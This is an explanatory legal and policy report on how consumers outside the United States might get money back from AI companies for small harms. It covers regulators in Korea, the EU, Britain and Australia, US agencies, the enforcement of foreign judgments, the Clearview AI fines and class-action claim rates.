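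In those earlier cases, the regulator had announced fines of 47.5 billion won for Google and 20.5 billion won for Apple over in-app payments, but had not finalized them when it began investigating ChatGPT. A new body replaced the regulator in October 2025, and neither appears to have published a decision on ChatGPT. OpenAI now offers Korean subscribers partial refunds that it doesn't offer in most countries. The investigation may have encouraged this, but the company could also have been responding to Korean consumer law in general.

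### What the Fair Trade Commission could do to AI contracts

The KFTC is studying the AI market. The Asia Business Daily's *KFTC Launches 'AI Service Market Survey' Targeting 46 AI Companies* (2026) reports that the study began in May with written questions to 29 developers of AI services and 17 companies, such as Samsung and Apple, that build AI into their products. A consumer survey was to follow in July, and a report by the end of the year. The study covers false or exaggerated advertising as well as competition. Its purpose is to guide policy, not to investigate any particular company, so it will not lead to refunds. The KFTC could use the findings to choose later cases.

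The KFTC's work on online shopping gives a better idea of what those cases might achieve. In April 2026 it corrected unfair terms at seven shopping platforms, including Coupang and Naver. The Asia Business Daily's *Open Market Terms Overhauled* reports that most of the platforms had disclaimed all responsibility for hacking, even if they were at fault. They now accept liability for intentional or negligent failures. The KFTC also changed a clause that sent disputes only to the platform's local court, and another that treated customers' silence as agreement to new terms.

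AI contracts contain similar terms, such as Anthropic's exclusion of direct damages and OpenAI's San Francisco forum clause. A Korean consumer would find it much harder to use a court in California than one in another district of Seoul, so the objection should apply more strongly. The KFTC has also corrected terms that let online platforms use customers' content permanently, and terms that let banks suspend a service for vague reasons, as BKL describes. AI companies' terms on user content and account closures could attract the same criticism.

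In November 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) persuaded the Chinese-owned shopping services AliExpress and Temu to correct 47 clauses, including ones that sent Korean consumers' disputes to courts in Hong Kong and Singapore. Nothing obvious prevents it from asking OpenAI to do the same. An arbitration clause would be somewhat harder to challenge because Korean law generally favours arbitration, but the KFTC could at least ask OpenAI to state that the exception for small claims covers Korean courts.

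Correcting the terms would remove the subscriber's main legal obstacle but would not pay her anything. The KFTC can sometimes obtain money for consumers through a consent decision, in which a company under investigation offers remedies and the case closes without a finding against it. In 2021 Apple settled a dispute over its treatment of Korean mobile operators by offering 100 billion won in support. About a quarter of this funded discounts on repairs and insurance for iPhone users. A discount on a future repair is worth less than cash, and owners whose phones never broke got little from it, but some users benefited without having to prove a loss.

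### Agencies in the European Union

National agencies enforce consumer law in the EU and coordinate their work under a 2017 regulation. The EU has no consumer agency of its own that can fine a chatbot company for misleading its customers. If a company treats consumers unlawfully across several member states, the national agencies can investigate together, agree on a common position and negotiate jointly with the company. Each agency must be able to order a company to stop a violation, impose fines and accept a company's promise to compensate consumers, but the regulation doesn't require member states to let agencies order compensation.

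Negotiation can work when the sums are clear. In 2021, after complaints about flights cancelled during the pandemic, 16 airlines promised the agencies and the European Commission that they would pay refunds on time and explain passengers' rights better. Many passengers had received vouchers they didn't want, and most could exchange them for money. The same approach would suit a case against a chatbot company that had wrongly charged subscribers across Europe. However, the airlines' passengers already had a specific right to a refund under EU law, which made it harder for the airlines to refuse.

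The best-known consumer case about a chatbot's false answers brought users no money. Italy's competition and consumer authority investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings, some of them in Italian. The warnings may prevent some harm, but they may also make it harder for a later victim to argue that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable.

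Privacy regulators can impose much larger fines than the $2,800 that the Korean regulator imposed on OpenAI over its March 2023 leak. In 2024, Italy's Garante fined the company €15 million, partly for failing to notify it of the same leak. The Italian decision also covered more serious matters, such as the lack of age checks, so the two fines are not directly comparable. OpenAI complained that the Italian fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period.

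The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses personal data and how people can object. This was arguably the most useful part of the decision for ordinary Italians. The Court of Rome later annulled the decision.

The man in Lyon can complain to France's data-protection authority without a lawyer. If the provider's main European base is in Dublin, the French authority will pass his complaint to the Irish one. If the complaint succeeds, the company could be ordered to correct or erase the false record, and fined if it disobeys. He would have a long wait, as Holmen has had.

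### Australia and Microsoft's Copilot price rise

The closest real case to a small overcharge by an AI company is the one the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) brought against Microsoft. In October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 home subscriptions in Australia and raised the annual fee from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. It told about 2.7 million subscribers that they could accept the new price or cancel. Subscribers found out about a third choice, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, only if they began to cancel.

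The ACCC sued Microsoft's Australian subsidiary and its American parent in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that they had misled these customers. It asked for penalties, costs, and redress for consumers. The maximum penalty for each violation is A$50 million, or more depending on the company's gains or turnover.

Ten days later Microsoft apologised and wrote to the subscribers. Those who moved to a Classic plan by the end of 2025 could get the price difference refunded, starting from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. For most people on the Personal plan this was A$50 (about US$33). If all 2.7 million subscribers had been entitled to at least A$40, the total would have exceeded A$100 million. But to get the refund, subscribers had to read an email and give up Copilot. Someone who had never wanted the more expensive plan but missed the email would have to rely on the court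 to order a better remedy.

The case suggests that an agency's lawsuit can get money to people before a court rules on it. None of the subscribers needed a lawyer. It helped that Microsoft has a large business in Australia, with a subsidiary that the ACCC could sue and a reputation to protect. A small foreign company that sold subscriptions only through its website might not have replied.

### The British power to order redress

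Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Before that, it had to persuade a court. The CMA can now fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate consumers, as long as the measures are proportionate. The company can appeal.

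The CMA can use these powers against foreign companies that direct their business at British consumers. If OpenAI had charged subscribers in London after they cancelled, the CMA could order it to refund all of them, including those who never complained. In theory, this is the most direct way to get a refund for small harms in any of the countries discussed here.

The CMA chooses its own cases, however, and a consumer can't make it take one. Its first investigations under the new powers, announced in November 2025, concerned hidden fees and pressure selling by companies such as ticket sellers, driving schools and a gym chain. The power also covers only certain consumer laws, so it would not help a person who had been defamed by a chatbot but had never bought anything from the company.

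### American agencies and foreign victims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act for people outside the United States. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 extended the FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices to foreign commerce where the practice is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involves important conduct there. A company that designs its billing system in San Francisco and overcharges people in Seoul could meet the second condition. The Act allows "restitution to domestic or foreign victims".

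The US SAFE WEB Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share evidence with foreign agencies and gather evidence for them. The Korea Fair Trade Commission could therefore ask the FTC for help in obtaining relevant documents that OpenAI kept in California. Congress has renewed the Act for limited periods, and the latest renewal, passed in 2020, expires on 30 September 2027.

The FTC lost its main tool for obtaining refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A court had ordered Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion for misleading payday-loan borrowers about what they would owe, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order. It held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, on which the FTC had relied for decades, allowed a court to stop unlawful conduct but not to order the return of money. The SAFE WEB Act doesn't restore this tool, because it gives foreign victims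 only the remedies that the FTC already has.

The FTC can still obtain refunds in other ways, but they are slower or narrower. It can go through its own administrative procedure and then ask a court for money, if it shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also go straight to court if the company broke certain rules. One of these, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers online subscriptions. It requires companies to get customers' informed consent before charging them and to provide a simple way to stop the charges.

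The FTC used that statute against Amazon, which it accused of signing people up for Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. An estimated 35 million customers were eligible for refunds, an average of about $43 each. Many were to receive their money automatically.

The refunds went to customers in the United States. The SAFE WEB Act permits the FTC to include people abroad but does not require it to, and the agency has little political reason to spend its budget on them. But after Western Union agreed in 2017 to pay $586 million for allowing fraudsters to use its money-transfer service, the American authorities ran a compensation scheme that accepted claims from victims in other countries. The subscriber in Seoul can report her overcharge through econsumer.gov, a website that the FTC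 and agencies in dozens of other countries use to share complaints. The site will not resolve her dispute, but many similar reports could prompt an investigation.

### Whose losses the American states are suing over

State governments have been more aggressive towards OpenAI than the FTC has. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight October cases share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. They also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and financial harms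 such as poor tax advice.

A person in Seoul or Lyon could have suffered any of these harms from the same product. But a state attorney general normally sues to protect the people of that state. Penalties would go to the state, and any compensation would usually go to consumers there. A Korean who lost money on ChatGPT's tax advice would probably receive none of this money, even if all nine states win.

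Foreign users could benefit in other ways. If OpenAI has to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, it may find it simpler to make the change everywhere. The lawsuits could also make internal documents public, which lawyers in other countries could use. However, a settlement might apply only to accounts in the states that sued, and OpenAI has no duty to extend it to anyone else.

### Money returned to users

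The size of a fine tells a victim very little, as the main cases show.

| Case | Fine or penalty | Money for users |
|---|---|---|
| Korean privacy regulator and OpenAI, 2023 | 3.6 million won (about $2,800) | None |
| Italian Garante and OpenAI, 2024 | €15 million, annulled in 2026 | None |
| Italian consumer authority and DeepSeek, 2026 | None | None |
| ACCC and Microsoft, from 2025 | Requested from the court | Refunds, typically A$40 or A$50 a year, for subscribers who changed plan in time |
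| FTC and Amazon, 2025 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion, for customers in the United States |

The Garante's fine was several thousand times larger than the Korean one, but users received nothing from either. The two cases that produced refunds concerned subscription charges. A company's records show who paid these and how much, so it can return the money without asking anyone to prove a loss. A false accusation leaves no record of what the victim is owed, so the man in Lyon should expect at most a correction from an agency, and would need to go to court for compensation.

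Both refund schemes were also for customers in the agency's own country. The subscriber in Seoul would do better to complain to the KFTC than to any American agency. From 2027 the KFTC should have a representative in Korea to deal with, as well as the power to suspend a provider's business, a threat that a large provider would take more seriously than a fine of a few thousand dollars. But the KFTC would have to decide that the overcharging was common enough to pursue, and a single complaint about $20 is unlikely to persuade it.

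## Enforcing a foreign judgment or fine against an AI company

A company that loses a case or receives a fine might not pay. The winner must then find assets that a court can seize, and the best-known AI providers keep most of their assets in the United States.

### Property in the claimant's own country

A Korean court that has ruled against an American provider can seize the provider's Korean bank account. It can also order a local business that owes the provider money to pay the claimant instead, which may be the most useful option against a company that sells subscriptions. NICE, the Korean firm that processes card payments for ChatGPT, presumably holds subscribers' money for a while before passing it on. A claimant could ask the court to seize whatever NICE owes OpenAI at that moment.

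OpenAI's Korean subsidiary is a separate company, so a creditor of the American parent cannot normally seize money in the subsidiary's bank account. The creditor might be able to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but that would not be worthwhile for a small debt.

Claimants in the EU can enforce judgments against property in other member states. Under the Brussels I Recast Regulation, a French judgment takes effect in Ireland without a separate recognition procedure. If the man in Lyon won against OpenAI Ireland, he could enforce the judgment in Ireland with a standard certificate from the French court. The Irish courts could refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a failure to notify the company of the lawsuit in time. The Regulation covers defamation and privacy claims, and it applies to orders to stop harmful conduct as well as awards of money.

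### Recognition in California

If the provider has no property in the claimant's country, the claimant has to seek enforcement in a place where it does. For many AI companies that means California, which has adopted the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act. Legalmondo's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Titles in California* explains that the claimant must start a new lawsuit there. The judge does not retry the original dispute, but the claimant must show that the judgment meets the Act's conditions.

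The Act applies only to judgments that award or deny a sum of money and are final, conclusive and enforceable in the country that issued them, according to Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1715*. It therefore doesn't cover an order to delete data or stop repeating a false statement. It also excludes "a fine or other penalty", so a Korean or Italian regulator cannot use it to collect a fine from OpenAI in San Francisco. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' punishments.

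A long dispute over photographs of Picasso's work tested what counts as a penalty. Yves Sicre de Fontbrune owned the rights to the photographs, and Alan Wofsy, an American art editor, reproduced some of them. In 2001 a Paris court ordered Wofsy to stop and to pay 10,000 francs (about €1,500) for each further violation. French law calls such a payment for disobeying a court order an *astreinte*. In 2012 another French judge found that Wofsy had disobeyed and awarded de Fontbrune €2 million.

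A federal judge in California dismissed de Fontbrune's attempt to collect, reasoning that the *astreinte* was a penalty. An appeals court disagreed in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), explaining that the French court had awarded the money in a civil case to enforce a private person's rights.

The ruling could help the man in Lyon. A Californian court could not use the Act to enforce a French order to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation. But if the company disobeyed and the French court turned the *astreinte* into a fixed sum payable to him, he could argue that the Act covers that sum. Enforcement could take many years. De Fontbrune died during the first appeal, and IP Update's *A Work of Art?* (2022) reports that the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings in July 2022, 21 years after the original order.

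A court can also recognise part of a judgment, as a Californian court held in an appeal over a Mexican judgment described in Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2014). If a Korean court awarded the victim of a data leak five times their loss, as Korean privacy law allows, a Californian court that regarded the excess as a penalty could still recognise the compensation.

### When California refuses

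The Act lists reasons to refuse a judgment that otherwise qualifies, and the company must prove that one applies. The reasons in Justia's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 1716* (2023) include the foreign court's lack of jurisdiction, late notice to the defendant, fraud, and conflict with the public policy of California or the United States.

For California to enforce a foreign judgment, the foreign court must have had jurisdiction both under its own law and on a basis that California accepts. Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1717* lists several bases that are always sufficient. One is that the company agreed to the foreign court's jurisdiction before the case began. OpenAI's European contract lets British users sue in their local courts, so a judgment they win there against OpenAI's American company should easily pass this test.

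The man in Lyon has no such agreement. If the French court took his case under Article 14 of the Civil Code only because he lives in France, a California judge would probably find that insufficient. His case would be stronger if he showed that the company sold subscriptions in France and that the accusation harmed him there.

The subscriber in Seoul faces a different objection, because California can refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the lawsuit broke an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere, and OpenAI's contract requires arbitration. A Korean court might find the arbitration clause unfair and award her $20, but a Californian court could treat the same clause as a reason not to recognise the judgment. The Californian court may still recognise it if the subscriber shows a good enough reason. She could argue that the clause left her without an affordable remedy, but suing in California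 to have the judgment recognised would cost her far more than $20.

Courts need some of these grounds for refusal, even though they can look like protection for American companies. Russian broadcasters sued Google in Russia for closing their YouTube accounts, although their contracts named courts elsewhere. The Russian courts imposed penalties that kept doubling until the total was many times larger than the world economy. In January 2025 the High Court in London barred the broadcasters from enforcing those judgments outside Russia. If every foreign judgment were enforceable, the broadcasters could have pursued Google's property in any country.

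### False statements and the SPEECH Act

American law has a stricter rule for foreign defamation judgments. Congress passed the SPEECH Act in 2010 after several foreign libel cases against American writers. In the best-known case, a Saudi businessman sued the author Rachel Ehrenfeld in London over a book that sold only 23 copies in England. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fair Use, the First Amendment, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* concludes that the Act makes such judgments "exceedingly difficult" to enforce.

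The U.S. *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010) would require the man in Lyon to prove either that French law protected free speech at least as well as American law in his case, or that an American court would also have found the company liable. He is unlikely to prove the first, because French defamation law presumes bad faith and leaves the defendant to disprove it. He might prove the second, because as a private person he would generally need to show negligence rather than actual malice. His case would be much stronger if he had told the company about the false record, it had done nothing, and an employer had then read the accusation and believed it.

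He would also have to show that the French court's jurisdiction met American constitutional standards and that the judgment was consistent with section 230, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. He would argue that the chatbot itself composed the accusation.

Pursuing a modest award would be risky. If the company successfully opposed enforcement under the SPEECH Act, the court would normally order him to pay its reasonable legal fees, which could easily exceed the few thousand euros he had won in France. The company could also ask an American court to declare the judgment unenforceable before he tried to collect. It would keep its defences under the Act even if it had taken part in the French case.

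Suing under the GDPR might not avoid the problem. The Act defines defamation to include any "similar claim" that speech is false and has damaged someone's reputation or caused distress. A claim that the chatbot's output is inaccurate personal data seems close to that. He would have a better chance of enforcing an award for something other than the false statement, such as the company's refusal to tell him what data it held about him.

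### The treaties

Under the 2019 Judgments Convention of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, member countries must generally recognise each other's civil judgments. HCCH lists the EU (except Denmark), the UK, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra as parties. Kosovo ratified the convention on 30 November 2026, according to HCCH's *Kosovo ratifies the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions* (2026). The United States signed it in March 2022 but had not ratified it as of September 2026, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia have not signed it.

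American ratification would be of limited help. The convention's text, reproduced in Britain's *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024), excludes defamation, privacy and administrative matters. The man in Lyon therefore could not use it for his main claims, and regulators could not use it to collect fines. It also excludes interim orders like the one Offlimits obtained over Grok's sexualised images. A court can refuse to enforce a judgment if the claimant sued in one country after agreeing to sue in another, so a forum clause could still stop the subscriber in Seoul from enforcing a judgment, even if both countries joined.

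The convention is more useful between Britain and the EU. A Londoner who wins a refund from the French AI company Mistral can ask a French court to enforce the judgment if the case began after the convention took effect in the UK in July 2025 and has a sufficient connection with Britain.

An older Hague treaty, the 2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, provides for enforcing judgments from a court the parties chose in their contract. It does not apply if a party is a consumer, according to HCCH's *2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005). The 2019 convention does cover consumer contracts, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025).

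Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. More than 170 countries, including the United States and South Korea, have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts must enforce foreign awards unless the award conflicts with public policy or the losing party proves one of a few defects, such as an invalid arbitration agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce awards against consumers on those grounds, as the High Court in London did in Chechetkin's case.

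However, the arbitration clause has an advantage for a consumer who wins. If the subscriber in Seoul won an arbitration in California under OpenAI's terms, a California court could confirm the award directly, and OpenAI would have little basis to object to a procedure its own contract required. For someone who has lost $50,000, such an award could be more useful than a Korean judgment.

### Clearview AI

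Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company based in New York, is the clearest example of what happens when a company stays beyond the reach of foreign enforcement. Its software collects pictures of faces from the public internet, according to *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025). A customer can upload a photo of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person. Several European regulators found that the company had collected these images unlawfully.

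| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| UK | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines total more than €100 million, and none of the regulators has reported collecting any of it. Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could face consequences if they travelled to Europe. Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to delete Australians' pictures in 2021, then decided in 2024 that pursuing the company further was not worth the resources.

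Clearview appealed its British fine and won in October 2023. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that it won because a tribunal accepted that it served only police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the judges found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt it from British law. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the penalties were justified.

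Clearview then took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's arguments as described by its opponent, the campaign group Privacy International. British data-protection law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its work relates to its customers' monitoring in the way the law requires. It adds that even if it does, the law should not cover services to foreign states. Privacy International replied that only states can claim that protection, and that Clearview cannot use this defence if the judges find that it monitors people itself. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

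A victory for the regulator would establish that British law covers companies like Clearview, but it would not make Clearview pay the £7.5 million fine. The lower tribunal would still have to consider the fine, and Clearview has no known property in Britain. New York's and California's laws on foreign judgments both exclude fines.

Clearview AI nonetheless seems to take the British case seriously. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview may be exaggerating to persuade the judges. But a company might also worry that a final ruling would put off investors and customers, even if no American court would enforce it.

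Americans whose pictures Clearview collected have had trouble getting money too. In a proposed class settlement, the company said it could not afford to pay cash and offered them a 23% stake in its value instead. A European with an enforceable judgment might therefore have found little to collect. An appeals court threw out the settlement in July 2026. *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* (Law360) reports that the judges called its benefits "meager", and *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (Bilyk, 2026) adds that they thought it mainly preserved the lawyers' chance of a large payday.

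### Companies with more to lose

Clearview is an extreme case because it has no European subscribers to lose and can take the European faces it needs for its database from the internet. OpenAI, by contrast, has an Irish company, staff in several European cities, and millions of paying users. When Italy fined it, OpenAI asked an Italian court to annul the fine instead of ignoring it.

A local subsidiary makes payment more likely, but payment can still be slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies and collected only a small fraction, mainly because the companies appealed and Irish law does not require them to pay until a court confirms the fine.

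Many AI companies are harder to collect from than OpenAI but easier than Clearview. Suppose a start-up in Austin has no office in Europe but sells an app to people in France through Apple's App Store. Apple collects the subscribers' money and later pays the start-up its share. A claimant with a French judgment could try to seize that share while Apple's Irish company still owed it to the start-up. This would be easier than suing again in Texas, but the claimant would still need a lawyer, and the start-up might be due only a few hundred euros.

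### Blocking a service or acting against its partners

Authorities that cannot collect money can sometimes stop a company from doing business in their country. In January 2025, Italy's Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data after the Chinese company replied that European law did not apply to it. The chatbot's app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The following month, DeepSeek suspended downloads in South Korea on the advice of the privacy regulator, and restored them about ten weeks later after changing how it handled data. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked, which limited both the harm to users and the pressure on the company.

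Brazil went much further against X. The company had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative during a dispute over orders to block accounts. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the whole platform. He also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and took about 11 million reais ($2 million) from them towards X's fines. Within six weeks X had named a representative, complied with the orders and paid what it still owed, and the judge restored the service.

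The block worked, but more than 20 million Brazilians lost access to the service, and anyone who got around the block risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Starlink also had to pay another company's debt, which gives foreign companies a reason to keep their money out of the country. Blocking a chatbot could do more damage than blocking a social network if people rely on the chatbot for work. A block would be far out of proportion to the Seoul subscriber's $20, and it would hardly help the man in Lyon if an employer in Geneva could still ask the chatbot about him.

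Authorities can also act against a company's local customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using Clearview. Unlike Clearview, the police could not ignore the regulator. Fines like this can close a market to a company, but they don't remove anyone's facial images from its database.

### Resistance from the United States

American courts have sometimes shielded companies from foreign orders to remove information. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google hide a company's websites from its search results worldwide. At Google's request, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, citing section 230. An American court could also block a French order requiring an American company to stop its chatbot from making an accusation anywhere in the world. The man in Lyon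 has a better chance if he asks only for an order covering France or the EU.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations unfairly target American technology companies. The threat may make governments hesitate to fine or block an American AI provider, and individuals with small claims depend most on regulators. The memorandum does not change the rules a Californian judge applies to a private person's foreign judgment.

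## Does practical accountability exist for small harms?

A sceptic could argue that AI companies never really pay for the small harms they cause abroad. The argument has five premises:

1. AI services cause many small losses to people in other countries.
2. Pursuing one of these losses costs more than it yields.
3. Contracts and procedural law often prevent people from pooling their claims.
4. Public agencies seldom return money to the people harmed.
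5. Orders against a company are hard to enforce abroad.

The sceptic concludes that providers do not bear the cost of small harms.

The sceptic's conclusion follows from the five statements only if the obstacles to suing, pooling claims, agency action and enforcement all affect the same person, because someone who can get money back in any one way has a remedy. The sceptic also has to assume that companies have no reason of their own to pay, such as wanting to keep their customers.

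### How common small losses are

Nobody seems to have measured how many people lose small sums through AI services. General consumer surveys are the nearest evidence, and they disagree widely. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth et al., 2025) estimated that 72% of consumers in Britain had at least one problem in a year with something they had bought or used. The European Commission's *Consumer conditions survey* (2025) put the figure for the EU at about 23%. Much of the gap is probably because the British survey counted anything that caused stress or took up time, including late trains. Neither survey treats AI services as a separate category.

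The largest documented case of small AI-related losses is the Copilot price rise, which affected about 2.7 million Australian subscribers. According to Comms Room's *ACCC says Microsoft misled 2.7 million Australians on Microsoft 365 upgrades*, Microsoft extended the change worldwide in January 2025, with increases that varied by country. Many more people may therefore have paid extra without knowing there was a cheaper plan.

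Surveys also miss losses that people don't notice, as CTSI, the professional body for British trading standards officers, points out. This matters more for AI than for furniture. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong tax advice may never learn that they overpaid, and the man in Lyon may never find out why an employer turned him down. The sceptic's claim about the number of losses is a plausible guess, which governments could test cheaply by adding a few questions about AI services to the surveys they already run.

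### What happens when people ask for their money

Suing over $20 costs more than it recovers, but emailing the seller is still worthwhile. In the British survey, the median loss was £32 (roughly $40), including the value of time spent on the problem. People took some action in 78% of incidents. They usually contacted the seller, and they took legal action in only 1% of the incidents where they acted. When they asked for a full or partial refund, sellers gave one 83% of the time.

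This is the best evidence against the sceptic, though it may make foreign AI companies look more accountable than they are. The survey covered everything from trains to furniture, so most of the sellers were presumably in Britain, and people are more likely to ask for a refund when they have a good case. People acted in only 48% of incidents involving purchases made through social media, but in 80% of those involving automatic renewals, which are the closest comparison to a chatbot subscription.

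In the EU, about a quarter of people who had a problem did nothing about it. Of these, 57% thought complaining would take too long, 51% thought it was unlikely to succeed and 45% thought the sum was too small. The British survey suggests that people did nothing for at least two reasons. Some thought the problem wasn't serious enough. The median value of the product in these cases was £30, and ignoring the problem may have been a sensible use of their time. Others expected to fail, and the median value in their cases was £189. Addario and colleagues also found that young people and people in financial difficulty were more likely to do nothing, so a system that relies on complaints helps them least.

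AI can make complaining easier. A chatbot can find the relevant contract term, write the Seoul subscriber's complaint in English and fill in a small-claims form within minutes. It can't reduce the court fee or the cost of serving papers in the United States. So it helps most with refund requests, which already succeed fairly often, and least with individual lawsuits.

The effect on group claims could be larger. Under the earlier assumptions about fees and the chance of winning, a case that costs $3 million needs a million clients to break even if each lost $20. If AI cut the cost of the case to $300,000 and the cost of handling each client to 50 cents, it would need only 120,000. These savings are hypothetical, and companies can use the same tools to refuse complaints and defend lawsuits.

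### Few people collect from a group claim

Whether people can pool their claims depends on where they live. A subscriber in Seoul cannot join a class action for damages, but one in Amsterdam or Sydney might be able to. Even when a group reaches a settlement, most of its members may get nothing.

The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) covers 149 consumer cases, using data from seven companies that administer American settlements. In cases where people had to file a claim, the median claim rate was 9% of those who received a notice. The average weighted by the number of notices was only 4%. Claim rates averaged about 10% when administrators mailed a packet with a claim form, but 3% when they relied mainly on email, which an AI company would probably choose. Offers of larger payments were not associated with higher claim rates.

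The FTC also showed settlement emails to an online panel. Fewer than half of the participants understood that the emails concerned a settlement or refund, and only about 40% understood what they had to do to get paid. Participants were most willing to open emails whose subject line didn't mention a class action. They may have suspected that the others were scams, which is reasonable when an unexpected email offers money.

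The FTC's refunds show how much the claim form matters. When the agency has a reliable list of customers and posts them cheques, about 67% cash them. When people have to apply, generally 5% to 20% do. These cases differ in other ways too, but the gap is large. If a company had overcharged a million subscribers, a 3% claim rate would mean 30,000 payments, compared with 670,000 if 67% cashed a posted cheque. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* concludes that settlements should pay people without a claim form whenever possible. That should usually be possible for a chatbot company, which already has its subscribers' payment details.

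### Does it matter who gets the money?

Some legal scholars think low claim rates don't matter. Gilles and Friedman (2006), in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*, argue that in small-claims class actions there is generally no legitimate utilitarian reason to care whether the victims receive compensation. The aim is to make the company pay the full social cost of its conduct, which removes the incentive to repeat it. If a company overcharges a million subscribers by $20 each, it profits by $20 million even though each subscriber's loss is small. On this view, even a settlement in which most of the money goes to lawyers can deter misconduct. Friedman had a professional interest in the question, since he represented the merchants in the class action against American Express that the Supreme Court later blocked.

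There is some evidence that class actions deter corporate misconduct. *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?* (Fitzpatrick, 2022) describes a 1981 study of white bread, which resembles a chatbot subscription in that many people buy it and each loses little if the price is too high. The economists compared bakers' mark-ups between 1965 and 1976 with the budget of the federal antitrust authorities. Bigger budgets coincided with lower mark-ups only from 1972. The economists concluded that bakers had come to fear private class actions, which produced settlements almost ten times as large as government fines. Mark-ups are only an indirect sign of price-fixing, and an endowment of the American trial lawyers' association supported Fitzpatrick's paper. But he also cites later studies of securities class actions, all but one of which found less misconduct where the threat of a lawsuit was greater.

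Deterrence is harder to separate from compensation than Gilles and Friedman suggest. In some settlements the company pays only the people who file claims. If a company overcharged a million subscribers by $20 each and 3% of them claimed the money back, it would pay out $600,000. Even after legal fees, it could keep most of the $20 million. Gold (2016), in *Compensation's Role in Deterrence*, makes the related argument that a settlement that gives victims little also does less damage to the company's reputation.

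Foreign users are usually outside an American class and receive nothing from its settlement, but they benefit from deterrence if the company changes its conduct everywhere. Rubenstein (2006), in *Why Enable Litigation?*, treats small-claims litigation as a public good because its benefits reach people who took no part in it. Fitzpatrick examined every class settlement in the American federal courts over two years and found that almost a quarter required the defendant to change its behaviour. However, a company could limit such a change to American accounts.

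### Refunds, competition and reputation

A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so a company that refuses to refund a wrongful $20 charge risks losing much more than it saves, particularly if a competitor offers a similar service at the same price. That risk gives even a foreign company a reason to treat paying customers decently, and it is probably why most disputes of this kind never reach a lawyer.

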